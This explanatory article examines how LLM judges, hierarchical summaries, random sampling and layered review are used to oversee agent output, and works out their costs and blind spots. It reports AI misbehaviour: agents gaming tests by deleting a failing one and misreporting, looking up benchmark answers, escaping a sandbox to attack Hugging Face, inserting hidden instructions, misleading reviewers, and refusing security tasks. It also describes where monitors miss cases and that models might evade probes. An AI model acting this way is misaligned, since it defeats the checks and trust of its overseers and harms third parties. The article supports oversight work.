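# The limits of LLM judges and log summaries for overseeing AI output at scale

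## How language models are used to read the output of other models

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Companies and public institutes now run LLMs as agents, which work on a task in a loop, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and choosing each step based on the last result. Agents produce a great deal of text, and anyone who wants to know how an agent behaved has to find out from that text. Developers increasingly use a second language model to read it. When the second model grades or classifies the agent's output, people call it an LLM judge. It can also condense many records into a summary short enough for a person to read.

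The quickest way to summarize what an agent did over several thousand runs is with a score, usually the share of tasks it completed. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a post by the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the average pass rate useful but warns that it can hide important differences. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on a range of benchmarks and used a language model to help read the records from four of them. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers on a public website instead of solving the problem, and others had paid for flights with the wrong credit card.

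Scores can also be too low. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a run in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. On another benchmark, the same model first scored 42%. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, the score rose to 95%. In each case, someone had to examine how the model did the task and how it was graded to find the problem.

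### Tokens, trajectories and logs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A 50,000-token record is therefore about 37,500 words, roughly the length of a short novel.

A trajectory is the full record of one run of an agent, including its messages, written reasoning, tool calls and the tools' replies. Many writers call it a "transcript" or "trace", and Anthropic treats the three words as synonyms. Anthropic separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked" in its last message, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Someone who has only the trajectory must look for a tool's reply that confirms the agent's claim, and sometimes there is none.

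A log is the stored record of many trajectories or conversations. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) counts any record that arises from using an AI system as part of the log, including timestamps, token counts and error codes. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes such logs as semi-structured. The software around the agent sets the structure, which shows which call happened inside which and which model made it, but the content is free text. A short program can count the failed tool calls in a million trajectories, but it cannot easily determine whether the agent misled a customer.

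The choice of logging software also determines what a later reader can find out, because some systems record an agent's reasoning or permissions and others don't. If a log omits permissions, for example, a reader can't tell from it whether the agent was allowed to delete a file. Wang and colleagues caution that even a detailed log may not contain enough evidence to answer the question at hand.

### What an LLM judge does

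The simplest automatic reader is a keyword search, and a worked example from Dubois and colleagues shows its limits. Agents did worse than expected on a set of computer-security puzzles. The researchers read a sample of the low-scoring trajectories and saw agents declining to carry out key steps, which the agents often described as too dangerous. To find out how common this was, the researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few cases but missed others. Models phrase their refusals in many ways, and some refuse without using any of the obvious words, so finding those cases takes a reader that responds to meaning.

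An invented example shows how a judge reads a trajectory. A developer asks a coding agent to repair a program that calculates postage, and scores the run by whether the program's tests pass. The trajectory has eight messages, and message 1 is the task. In message 2 the agent runs the twelve tests, and message 3 lists two failures. The agent edits the program in message 4, but message 5 shows that one test, for parcels over 20 kilograms, still fails. In message 6 the agent says that this test looks outdated and deletes it. Message 7 shows that all eleven remaining tests pass. In message 8 the agent tells the developer that it has fixed the program and that all tests pass, and the run is automatically scored as a pass.

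The judge receives these eight messages together with a rubric, the written list of questions or criteria that it must apply. Here the rubric has three questions, and a competent judge would return something like this:

| Question in the rubric | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent change or remove any test? | Yes | In message 6 the agent deleted the test for heavy parcels |
| Is the agent's closing report accurate and complete? | No | Message 8 leaves out the deletion |
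| Did the agent alter any file outside the project? | No | The edits in messages 4 and 6 were to project files |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built a system that uses LLM judges to search its own test runs for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it works. Each judge is given the transcript of a run, information about the intended solution, and a rubric. The rubric has a category for each way of cheating already known for that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and a general "other" category. For every category that applies, the judge returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can go straight to the passage. Three different models review each transcript, and CAISI reported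 the detections whose average confidence was 5 or more.

Anthropic's guide recommends using a separate LLM judge for each criterion, letting the judge answer "Unknown" when there is little evidence, and closely comparing its grades with those of human experts.

The postage case is an example of grading, in which the judge measures one output against fixed criteria. The result may be a set of yes-or-no answers or a number. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on the method, includes a prompt in which the judge checks an answer against a reference answer, identifies the mistakes and then gives a rating from 1 to 10. It also includes prompts for comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question. Researchers often test judges on such pairs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent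 Information* (2025) uses pairs in which people or GPT-4 had already preferred one answer, and checks whether the judge scores that answer higher.

Oversight mostly calls for flagging, in which the judge searches a mass of largely harmless output for the few cases that a person should look at. CAISI's search for cheating is an example. A judge that is good at choosing the better of two essays could still miss the one bad run in a thousand, so flagging needs its own measures. Recall is the share of bad cases that the judge flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually bad.

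When bad cases are rare, a judge can have high recall and a low false-alarm rate but still have low precision. Suppose 20 of 1,000 trajectories are bad, and a judge flags 16 of them along with 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 5%, but only 16 of the 65 flagged trajectories are bad, a precision of about 25%. Whoever checks the flags will spend about three quarters of their effort on harmless trajectories.

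### Summaries of summaries

Some behaviour is visible only across many records. A single click on a web page looks the same whether the agent is testing the page for its owner or is one of thousands clicking on advertisements to defraud the advertiser. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* to explain why Anthropic wanted more than a judge that looks at one interaction at a time.

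A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and one interaction with an agent that operates a computer can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Sumers and colleagues therefore work in stages. A model first reduces each interaction to a few hundred tokens that cover the user's intent and any real-world results. The model then reads hundreds of these short summaries together and writes a second summary, usually about everything that one user has done. This second summary includes a harm rating, which staff use to decide what to review, and citations to particular interactions, which they use to check the summary against the original text. A summary made from summaries of single trajectories or interactions is called a hierarchical summary.

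Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to study how a model's behaviour changes during training. They trained an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players, each in charge of a European power, compete for territory. Players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes break them. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earn a high numerical reward. Most of the reward came from gaining supply centres, the territories that count towards victory. The model also earned 0.02 for each message it sent during the movement phases and lost 0.1 for a badly formed tool call.

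Each training batch contained 8 groups of 16 games, and the games in a group began under identical conditions. The algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each game's reward, then adjusted the model towards what it had done in the games that scored above that average. Yan and colleagues studied two training runs of 25 batches each, or 6,400 trajectories in total. The model improved in only one of the runs. Each trajectory records a whole game from the model's side, including its private reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and the updates to the board.

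A trajectory came to about 50,000 tokens, and the summaries covered a sample of 36 trajectories from each batch. The work had three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap model, cut each trajectory to about 10,000 tokens. The prompt asked for a timeline of the game, phase by phase, with the exact text of every message sent and every diary entry written.
2. The same model took the 36 summaries from a batch and cut them to a single summary of about 10,000 tokens. This prompt asked for common patterns, for differences between the best and worst games, and for new strategies, all with quotations from named trajectories.
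3. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger and costlier model, read the 50 batch summaries and proposed hypotheses about how behaviour had changed over training. Each hypothesis had a name, a description and a direction, increasing or decreasing.

One of the resulting hypotheses was that the model came to propose peace more and more often just before it attacked.

Fifty batches of 36 trajectories make 1,800 trajectories, or about 90 million tokens. (The paper gives its standard sample as 900 trajectories from the successful run alone, but 50 batch summaries require both runs, and the researchers' blog post also gives 1,800.) The first stage reduces this to about 18 million tokens, and the second to about 500,000. The model that proposes the hypotheses therefore reads about one token for every 180 in the original trajectories, and it depends on the two earlier stages to keep whatever matters.

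### The argument against relying on judges and summaries

The same blog post contains a compact version of a common argument. Large training runs, it says, can produce hundreds of millions or billions of tokens, and systems in public use produce trillions, so that human oversight of all AI output is becoming unfeasible. Developers respond with summaries and with judges that apply rubrics. The post objects that both are expensive, prone to hallucination and confined to "a small set of features you already know how to look for". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

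1. People cannot read everything that AI systems write.
2. Having language models judge or summarise all of it costs too much.
3. Judges and summarisers hallucinate, which means that they make statements the text they read does not support.
4. They attend only to known features, properties of the output that somebody named before the search began.
5. Developers therefore need other methods.

The post does not state the last step of its argument and goes straight to its method. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a few active entries in a long list of learned features, to label the Diplomacy games token by token. The argument's three objections are independent of each other. If language models became cheaper, for instance, the objection about cost would weaken, but the objections about hallucination and known features would not.

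Yan and colleagues argue more cautiously in the paper itself, where they present summaries and sparse autoencoders as complementary. They say the autoencoder picks up fine-grained habits of speech, while the summaries catch changes of strategy and failures that are hard to detect from activations alone.

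## Why people cannot read all of it

The argument's first premise is that people cannot read everything AI systems write. The two Diplomacy training runs, from a single research project about one board game, produced 6,400 trajectories of about 50,000 tokens each. That comes to 320 million tokens, or 240 million words. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed for English prose, reading them all would take a million minutes, or about 16,700 hours. One employee working full time, roughly 2,000 hours a year, would need a little over eight years.

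A single trajectory takes about 2.6 hours to read, so a researcher could read three in a working day. Even the 1,800 trajectories selected for summary would take one person more than two years. The 50 batch summaries total about 375,000 words, which one person could read in 26 hours.

The same sums work for larger amounts of text:

| Text | Words | Time for one full-time reader |
|---|---|---|
| One Diplomacy trajectory | 37,500 | 2.6 hours |
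| Both Diplomacy runs | 240 million | 8 years |
| A billion tokens | 750 million | 26 years |
| A trillion tokens | 750 billion | 26,000 years |

The assumed reading speed is too fast for agents' records, which are full of code, error messages and tool output that nobody reads as fast as a novel, but an experienced reviewer skims. At ten times the normal speed, one person would finish the Diplomacy games in ten months, and a well-funded project could pay for that. A trillion tokens would still take 2,600 years at that speed. The claim that people cannot read all of the output is therefore debatable for a single experiment, but very hard to dispute for a system in public use.

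### OpenAI's review of 50 petabytes

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then began searching its older records for similar behaviour, in the largest documented search of agents' past records. It reports its findings in a running account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Drawing on that account, Antipov (2026), in *50 петабайт улик* ("50 petabytes of evidence"), puts the archive at about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. OpenAI estimated that if all of it were ordinary English text, one person reading without a break at 240 words a minute would need about 66 million years.

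OpenAI's figure of 66 million years can be reconstructed. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so a reader who never slept would get through 126 million words a year, or 8.3 quadrillion words in 66 million years. Fifty petabytes is 50 quadrillion bytes, which works out to six bytes per word, enough for a five-letter word and a space when each character is stored as one byte. The estimate therefore treats every byte in the archive as prose. Someone who read for 2,000 hours a year would need about 290 million years.

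Much of the archive is probably not prose, since logs hold machine-readable data as well as text, and perhaps images and downloaded files. Logs can also contain the same text many times. An agent's model usually receives the whole conversation again at each step, so if the logging software stores each input in full, the log of a 50-step run holds the first message 50 times. Any compression would increase the reading time, since compressed text takes up fewer than six bytes a word. The 66 million years is best taken as an illustration of scale. Even if only one byte in a thousand were text that somebody needed to read, reading it would still take 290,000 working years.

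OpenAI has language models search the records first. According to Antipov, they look for episodes in which agents changed website content, got around access controls, or used passwords and other credentials. Several rounds of automated checks narrow the selection, and then employees examine each remaining case. The work uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. "We're working back through the records month by month," the company wrote, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). OpenAI expects the review to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*.

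Human review is slow even after the models have discarded nearly everything. Antipov reports that employees spend between 45 minutes and several days on each selected case, because they have to compare the logs with what the model did and what access it had. One full-time reviewer could close about 2,700 cases a year at 45 minutes each, but only 83 at three working days each. The total number of cases is uncertain, but the blogger thezvi, in *What Also Happened*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are together looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Twenty thousand cases would take one full-time reviewer between 7.5 and 240 years, depending on the average time per case. To finish within a year, OpenAI could easily hire enough people at the faster rate, but would need hundreds of trained investigators at the slower one.

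One of the Australian cases shows how the backlog can delay telling the people affected. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and told the state government after a 48-hour review. The evidence had apparently been in OpenAI's records for about three months before any person or model examined it, a delay the Guardian attributed to the volume of data.

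Volume was a problem even for investigators who had only one incident to study. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the attack on Hugging Face and estimated that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) lists the limits METR gave for its findings: the large number of records, activity that had never been recorded, and the use of other AI agents to help examine the data. More readers would have helped with the volume, but they could not have recovered the unrecorded activity.

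The supply of text is also growing faster than anyone could plausibly train readers. OpenAI has reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so even if every employee did nothing but check on agents, each would have about three workdays of agent activity to review every day. Public use adds much more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Rapidly scaling online storage to serve over 1 billion ChatGPT users* described a storage platform handling 22 million requests a second, and by late October the platform held more than 500 petabytes, according to *OpenAI Details How It Scaled Habitat Storage* (2026). That is ten times the size of the archive under review, though a storage platform holds much besides text written by models. The number of users gives a more informative, if rough, estimate. If each of a billion people received 500 words of replies a day, OpenAI would need more than four million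 full-time readers to keep up, and few users would want a stranger reading their conversations.

### Reading a random sample

One objection is that people don't need to read everything. A developer can read a random sample of trajectories and infer what the rest are like, as auditors do with invoices and factories do when they test bolts to destruction.

Random sampling works very well for common faults. Suppose an agent misreports its results in 10% of runs. A reviewer who reads 500 runs chosen at random will find about 50 bad ones, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to decide whether a new version of the agent is better or worse than the last. The precision depends on the size of the sample, and it is almost the same whether the 500 runs come from 50,000 or 50 billion, so the volume of output is no obstacle to this kind of measurement.

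A random sample with no bad cases still puts an upper limit on how common they are. By the rule of three, if none of the *n* sampled cases is bad, the true rate of bad cases is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To derive this, let *p* be the share of bad cases in the population. The chance that one randomly chosen case is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, because any higher rate would produce at least one bad case more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

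Three hundred clean runs therefore show that the fault rate is probably below 1%. Each further improvement in the limit needs a proportionally larger sample, and the cost in reading time depends on the length of the records. The reading times here assume that each record is as long as a Diplomacy trajectory:

| Clean cases read | Upper limit on the rate of bad cases | Reading time for one person |
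|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5 months |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 years |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 3,900 years |

Short records are much cheaper. A reviewer could read 300 chatbot conversations of 375 words each in a single working day.

Sampling fails in the case shown in the last row of the table. Suppose a company's agents carry out ten million runs in a month, and ten of them include a serious break-in. A team reads 3,000 runs at random, which is about four years of work for one person if the runs are long. The chance that the sample includes any of the ten is about 0.3%. If the team finds none, it can correctly conclude that the rate of break-ins is probably below one in 1,000, but in ten million runs that could mean anything from no break-ins to almost 10,000.

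How much this matters depends on the harm that one bad case can do. Nobody needs to know if an agent formats a table wrongly once in a million runs, but a single break-in at another company could do serious harm, and an average rate is a poor guide to such rare events.

Sampling rates can be low. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gives a rate of 0.2% for part of the company's internal traffic. At that rate, a reviewer has one chance in 500 of drawing any particular run. The chance of catching a fault is higher when it recurs. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes an unreleased OpenAI research model that inserted unrelated instructions into its summaries of tasks. OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. A random sample of 0.2% would have had about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, reviewers would have had to read more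 than a tenth of all the model's summaries.

A sample is more likely to include records from an incident that involves many agents. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack had left one record, a 0.2% sample would have had about a 75% chance of including at least one. However, that record might have come from an agent that did little more than post a message, and the reviewer would then have had to realise that the message was part of an attack.

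The estimate also holds only if the sample is drawn at random from all the activity the developer is worried about. Faults tend to cluster, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one kind of test. A team that sampled only customer conversations would have learned nothing about that test, no matter how many conversations it read. A sample also cannot include activity that the logging software failed to record.

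OpenAI also could not have relied on a sample of its 50 petabytes, because it wanted to tell affected organisations what had happened. It had notified more than 100 of them by the end of September. A sample would have given OpenAI a fair idea of how often its agents entered other people's systems, but it would have left most of the victims unidentified. To find particular cases, someone or something has to check every record that could contain one. Developers can use automated filters to choose what people review, which works better than choosing at random, but then the filter has to process everything.

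### Speed, difficulty and human error

Speed is one of two other obstacles that are easy to confuse with volume. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI's agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours. A person reading for 13 hours without a break can get through about 187,000 words, or five trajectories like the Diplomacy ones. A company with unlimited staff that read each day's records the next morning would have had a complete account of the attack, but too late to stop it. Reading the records afterwards still helps to find victims and prevent a repeat, but only a check that runs while the agent is working can interrupt it. Metz and Stone note that the models in the test lacked the systems that automatically review and block risky activity.

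The same incident shows that reading output does not help if nobody acts on what they find. OpenAI's models had reached the open internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed. The attack on Hugging Face came in July. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. People had seen the important evidence weeks before the attack, so a larger team of readers would not obviously have changed the outcome.

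The other obstacle is that outputs can be hard to judge. Even with plenty of time and only one short output to read, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether it is right. Scalable oversight tries to solve this problem. Sampling does not make individual outputs easier to judge.

Reviewers may overlook faults they are competent to recognize, especially when faults are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. Reading a transcript differs from searching an image, so the effect may be smaller or larger. But a reviewer of agents' records is usually looking for something much rarer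 than one case in a hundred, so it would be unwise to assume that the effect disappears.

Reviewers also trust fluent answers too much. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effects of training a model on human approval, a standard method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, using questions about long passages and programming problems with known answers. The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. People would presumably have done better with an afternoon for each answer, but someone with thousands of records to review doesn't have that much time,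 so volume makes the over-trust worse.

These errors weaken the rule of three, which assumes that the reader recognises every bad case in the sample. If a reader recognises only 70% of them, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.3/*n*, and 300 apparently clean runs rule out a fault rate above 1.4% instead of 1%. This correction is small for common faults but matters more when there is only one case to find, since a reader may pass over the right record even when it is on the screen. A second reader would double the hours and, if the two made their mistakes independently, reduce the share of missed cases from 30% to 9%. Their mistakes probably would not be independent, because a misleading report that fools one careful person is likely to fool another.

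## What it costs to have a model read everything

A person needs about 2.6 hours to read one Diplomacy trajectory, which costs $130 at a wage of $50 an hour. A language model can read and summarize the same trajectory for about four cents. LLM judges and summaries are far cheaper than human labour, so if having models read everything still costs too much, as the second premise of the argument holds, the reason must be the amount of text, or how often and how closely a model has to read it.

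### The bill for the Diplomacy summaries

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, at one price for tokens the model reads and a higher price for tokens it writes. Suppose a developer has *N* trajectories of *T* tokens each, and a reviewer goes over each trajectory *k* times, writing *W* tokens each time. If *r* is the price of a token read and *w* the price of a token written, the bill is

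*N* × *k* × (*T* × *r* + *W* × *w*)

The judge's instructions also count as input, though 1,000 tokens of instructions add only 2% to a 50,000-token trajectory. Many models write private reasoning before they answer, and providers generally charge for it as output.

Yan and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash for the first two stages of their summaries because it balanced cost and performance. Google's list price for the model in mid-2025 was $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. Claude Opus 4.5, which proposed the hypotheses at the end, cost $5 and $25. At those prices the whole exercise comes to about $81:

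| Stage | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 1,800 trajectories | 90 million | 18 million | $72 |
| Summaries of 50 batches | 18 million | 0.5 million | $7 |
| Hypotheses | 0.5 million | A few thousand | $3 |

Training the model cost about $30,000, and the summaries added roughly a quarter of 1% to that. In the first stage, writing 18 million tokens of summary cost $45 and reading 90 million tokens of Diplomacy cost $27. The actual cost was probably higher, because this estimate leaves out private reasoning, failed requests and trial runs of the prompts. But even ten complete attempts would have cost less than 3% of the cost of training.

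Summarising all 6,400 trajectories would have cost about $280 at the same prices, so money was hardly a reason to stop at 1,800. The context window may have been a reason, because the 128 summaries from a full batch would have come to 1.28 million tokens and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts only about a million. The second stage would therefore have needed an extra step.

Human labor was again the largest expense. Yan and colleagues asked three experts to rate 54 hypotheses, 14 of them from the summaries, on whether they were easy to apply and worth exploring. If each expert spent two minutes on each hypothesis, the ratings took 5.4 hours in total. At $50 an hour, that would cost $270, more than three times the cost of the summaries.

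### Volume, passes and the strength of the judge

A trillion tokens is 20 million trajectories of this length. The next table applies the formula to the Diplomacy sample and to a trillion tokens, assuming 500 tokens per verdict (a judge's answers with a short justification).

| Arrangement | Diplomacy sample | A trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one verdict per trajectory | $29 | $325,000 |
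| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two stages of summaries | $79 | $870,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one verdict per trajectory | $470 | $5.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two stages of summaries | $1,000 | $11 million |
| Thirty verdicts per trajectory at Claude Opus 4.5's price | $14,000 | $158 million |

A careful developer could easily need thirty verdicts, each from a separate pass, by giving each of ten criteria its own judge, as Anthropic advises, and running each judge on three models, as CAISI does. For the Diplomacy sample, this would cost almost half as much as the training and nearly 500 times as much as one verdict from the cheap model.

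Some of that cost is avoidable. Providers often charge much less for text that a model has just processed, because they can reuse the earlier computation. If rereading cost a tenth of the normal price, the thirty verdicts on the Diplomacy sample would cost about $3,200. A developer could also put all ten questions in one prompt, but would lose any accuracy gained by using separate judges.

Whether $870,000 or $158 million is too much depends on who is paying. OpenAI spends more than $870,000 every two days searching its 50-petabyte archive. A university group studying a trillion tokens would need a large grant to afford even the cheapest option in the table.

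A company that runs agents can more usefully compare a judge's cost with the cost of the agents themselves. An agent's model rereads the conversation at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 50,000, for a total of 1.275 million. A judge that reads the finished trajectory once reads 50,000, or 4% as much. The discount for reread text makes the agent's reading much cheaper, so the judge's reading costs about 29% as much as the agent's. Counting what the agent writes would lower both percentages.

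If a judge costs the same per token as the agent, having it read everything once costs well under a third as much as running the agent. That share stays the same whether a company has a thousand runs or a billion. A company that can pay for the agents can probably pay for one reading of their output, although this would still reduce its profits substantially.

The share rises quickly if the judge has to check the agent while it is still running. If the judge checks the same run after every 5,000 tokens and reads everything so far each time, the ten checks come to 275,000 tokens, 5.5 times as many as a single reading at the end. The judge could read only the latest part, but then it might miss the connection between a harmless-looking early step and a harmful later one.

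### Cheaper tokens and stronger judges

Prices have fallen a long way since March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 at $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written. At those prices, the first stage of the Diplomacy summaries would have cost $3,780 instead of $72. GPT-4 also could not have read a 50,000-token trajectory in one pass, because its context window was too short.

Cheaper tokens give developers a reason to run more agents for longer, so the total cost of having a model read everything may not fall. If output grows fifty-fold while the price per token falls fifty-fold, that cost stays the same. It becomes a problem for the developer only if the price of judging text falls more slowly than the price of producing it.

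Costs could fall much less if judges have to be strong. The fifty-fold fall compares GPT-4, the best model of its day, with a small, fast model. With Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models of late 2025, the first stage would cost $900, only about a quarter of the GPT-4 figure. Developers get the full benefit of falling prices if a fixed level of ability is enough, but they have to keep paying for models near the top of the market if they need a judge about as capable as the newest agent.

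How strong a judge must be depends partly on what it has to detect. A weak model can detect that an agent deleted a test, but it may not recognize how an odd-looking change to a network setting gives an agent access to the internet. Companies have made different choices. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic reviews its internal traffic with models weaker than the ones being monitored. OpenAI built its March 2026 monitor on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a large reasoning model.

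*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports experiments in which GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length, tried to detect misbehaviour in other models. The monitor's score was its recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases it correctly let through. Scores tended to rise when the watched model wrote longer reasoning, but reading that extra reasoning makes the judge more expensive to run. If the judge also reasons at length, it produces more output tokens, which are priced higher than the input tokens it reads. Five thousand tokens of private reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5 would cost 12.5 cents, half as much as reading a whole Diplomacy trajectory.

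A judge also adds delay when other work has to wait for it. In a refinement loop, one model writes a draft, a judge criticises it, and the first model tries again. Each round adds two requests, so two rounds turn one request into five. In *DTScribe*, Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes (2026) built such loops for small models that a company could run on its own machines. The models read technical documents and extracted 21 characteristics of a digital twin, a computer model that stays in step with a physical system. The paper advises practitioners to avoid LLM judges for the extraction, but recommends at least two rounds with an automated reasoner, a conventional program that checks a formal description for contradictions. An additional pass seems to have been more worthwhile where the check was exact.

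Classifiers that guard public chatbots against misuse have to be quick, because a user is waiting for the reply. Anthropic reported that the first version of its classifiers, described in January 2025, added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. For the version it described in January 2026, it gave a figure of about 1%. These classifiers look for a few specified kinds of dangerous content, which is a narrower job than judging an agent's conduct over a long run, so a general judge is unlikely to add as little as 1%. But the method Anthropic used to reduce the cost applies much more widely. It runs a check that needs very little compute on every conversation, and uses a more compute-intensive classifier only on the suspicious ones.

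### Layered review

Layered review orders reviewers from cheapest to most expensive. Each reviewer sends the next one only the cases it flags as suspicious, so the expensive reviewers see a small part of the total.

The expected cost follows directly. Every trajectory incurs the cost of the first layer, *c*₁. If the first layer passes on a share *p*₁, the second layer adds *p*₁ × *c*₂ per trajectory on average. If the second layer then passes on a share *p*₂ of what it receives, the third adds *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *c*₃, and so on:

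*c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*c*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*c*₄

Suppose a developer has a million trajectories as long as the Diplomacy ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges all of them and passes on 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 judges those and passes on a tenth. An investigating agent, which can search through related records, spends $5 on each remaining case and again passes on a tenth. A person then gives 45 minutes to each of the rest. The pass rates and the agent's price are invented, and the other costs come from the earlier examples:

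| Layer | Cases | Cost per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | $0.016 | $16,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50,000 | $0.26 | $13,000 |
| Investigating agent | 5,000 | $5.00 | $25,000 |
| Person | 500 | $37.50 | $19,000 |

The total is about $73,000, or seven cents a trajectory. Giving every trajectory to Claude Opus 4.5 would cost $260,000 before any investigation, and giving them all to the investigating agent would cost $5 million. The human work takes 375 hours, or under ten weeks for one employee.

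These savings depend heavily on the first layer's false-alarm rate. Bad cases are usually rare, so nearly everything the first layer passes on is harmless, and *p*₁ is roughly that rate. If Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on 20% of trajectories instead of 5%, and the later pass rates stayed the same, the total cost would rise to about $244,000 and the human work to 1,500 hours. The first layer's price matters much less, since making it free would save only $16,000.

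#### How recall multiplies

Each layer also misses some bad cases. Suppose the first layer flags 95% of the bad trajectories, and the second and third each flag 90% of the bad ones they receive. Overall recall is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%, so the system misses almost a quarter of the bad trajectories. For an overall recall of 90%, three equally good layers would each need about 96.5%.

The multiplication is exact only if each layer's recall is measured on the bad cases that reach it. Testing the layers separately on the same set of bad trajectories and multiplying the results may give too low a figure. The cases a cheap judge passes on tend to be the obvious ones, and a stronger judge will probably recognise nearly all of those. But a later layer cannot recover anything that an earlier one has discarded, so overall recall can never exceed the first layer's, however good the later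 layers are.

Designers therefore usually tune the first layer to flag even doubtful cases. They accept more false alarms and a more expensive second layer so that the first layer misses fewer bad cases.

Reviewers can also work in parallel, which raises both recall and cost, whereas layering them lowers both. Suppose two judges each read everything with a recall of 90%, and the system flags a case when either of them does. If their mistakes were independent, the system would miss only 1% of the cases it should catch. But false alarms also accumulate. Two judges that each flag 5% of harmless cases would together flag nearly 10%, and the developer would pay for two full readings.

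#### Why the first layer can be so cheap

An activation probe needs the least computation of any first layer. It is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total is high enough. A probe that uses 5,000 activations per token needs about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a judge with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a language model, needs about 30 billion to read the same token.

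The probe costs so little because the agent's own model has already computed the activations. But someone has to capture them during the run, so normally only the company running the model can use a probe. An outside investigator who has only the text would have to run a model over it again. Using sparse autoencoders with a separate reader model also means paying for that extra run.

*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, describes probes as a practical part of leading models' safety systems, with a good balance of cost and robustness. The two systems it discusses were built to stop people from misusing a model. Neither addresses the possibility that reinforcement learning could teach a model to avoid its probes.

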